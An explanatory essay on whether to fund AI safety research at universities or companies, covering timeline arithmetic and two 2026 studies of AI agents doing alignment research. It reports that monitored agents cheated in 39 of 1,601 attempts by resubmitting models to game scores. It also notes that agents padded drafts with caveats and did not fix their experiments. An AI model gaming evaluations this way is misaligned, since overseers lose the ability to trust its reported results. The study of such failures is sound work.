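Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder can pay for either an existing team or a group of doctoral students at the same cost. The team adds 1 unit of useful safety work a year. The students add 0.3 units a year for five years and 2 units a year after that, so they add less than the team each year at first and more each year from the sixth year.

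| Years until very capable AI | Existing team | Doctoral students |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 31.5 |

The students overtake the team after eight and a half years. A funder who is sure that AI will arrive sooner should pay for the team, but few people can be sure. If AI is equally likely to arrive in three years or in twenty, the team produces 11.5 units on average and the students 16.2. The students then look better, even though there is a 50 percent chance that they will have barely started when AI arrives.

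That calculation treats a unit of work as equally valuable in both cases. With only three years left, fewer people would have had time to work on the problem, so each unit might matter more. In this example, the team is the better choice if a unit is worth more than about five and a half times as much in the short case. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it is, which helps explain why they disagree about universities.

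With longer timelines, researchers could also repeat doubtful experiments, and courts and legislatures could try out ideas such as law-following AI. Tests of today's models would probably become less relevant, while a good theory might last. Access to the newest model would still help, but academics would lose much less by waiting a year for it.

### AI systems that do safety research

AI systems can already do some safety research, which may change what each group can do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known problems in small language models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

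For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training the model on one chip and received a score. The agents could read one another's results. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

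A model that went from 60 to 80 out of 100 would have achieved half of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues combined the results from the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that work on all of them. A method that achieved 90 percent of the possible improvement on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would have an ordinary average of 50 percent but a geometric mean of 30 percent. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

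For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could try again and again, while the people couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scores, and some of those would be high by luck. If every method's true score were 20 points and the typical random error were 3 points, the best of 150 scores would be about 28. Luck can't explain the whole improvement, because the agents' methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark the agents had never seen.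 But the experiment doesn't show that agents are better researchers than people who can also learn from their mistakes.

Monitoring also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a more open-ended task. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, one on language models' personas and one on detecting when data has changed. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of access to Claude models, and computing for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

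They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but showed poor judgement about research. On the first question, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring different approaches but settled on one after 5 hours. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing the experiments. Both agents left more than half of their budget unspent.

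Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but companies have since released more capable models. The twelve collaborators they surveyed beforehand were too pessimistic about the agents' engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered that question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

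Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the difference in results probably comes mainly from the tasks. Chen's agents had a number to improve and could find out within an hour whether an idea worked, while Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as an answer. Many of the hardest questions in alignment also require that decision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems could produce convincing research on such questions with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers might then trust a model that isn't safe.

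### Counting researchers when AI does part of the work

If AI does some of the research, headcounts become a worse measure of effort. Three people spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, while their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The three people's time on site came to at most 18 working days, which a count of full-time equivalents would record as less than a tenth of one person's year.

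Suppose that engineering takes up 60 percent of a safety researcher's time and that AI makes it ten times faster. A project that used to take 100 days would take 46 (6 for engineering and 40 for everything else), so each researcher would finish about 2.2 times as many projects. If only company researchers had such tools, the 90 that McAleese counted at the four large companies would do as much as 196 people without them, which is more than the 131 at universities. If everyone had the tools, universities would be ahead again.

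Even if engineering took no time, researchers in this example could finish only two and a half times as many projects, because they would still have to choose questions and judge results. Kirgis's agents failed at these tasks. For now, AI may increase the value of people with good research judgement, which some of them developed during long doctorates. That advantage would shrink if newer models learned to make such choices well.

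### Access for academics

In 2026, academics could get access to company models through a company fellowship, among other ways. Chen gave a New York University email address but did the research as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Wen was at Berkeley. They and Kirchner, who worked at Anthropic, could experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Agents based on a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, used about 2,400 training examples to raise the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. The agents had used the same audit to choose their method, so the 65 percent result is probably somewhat inflated.

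No outsider could have run this experiment without the company's help, and under a fellowship the company still decides who gets that help. Universities can also work with government institutes. Kirgis's Princeton-led team included researchers from UK AISI, who supplied one of the unpublished papers.

But many experiments don't need special access. Chen's main tests used public models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each agent cost about $4 an hour to run. A university group could afford to run five agents for 48 hours, which would cost $960 plus the cost of the chips. By comparison, eight hours of one human researcher's time would cost up to $1,200.
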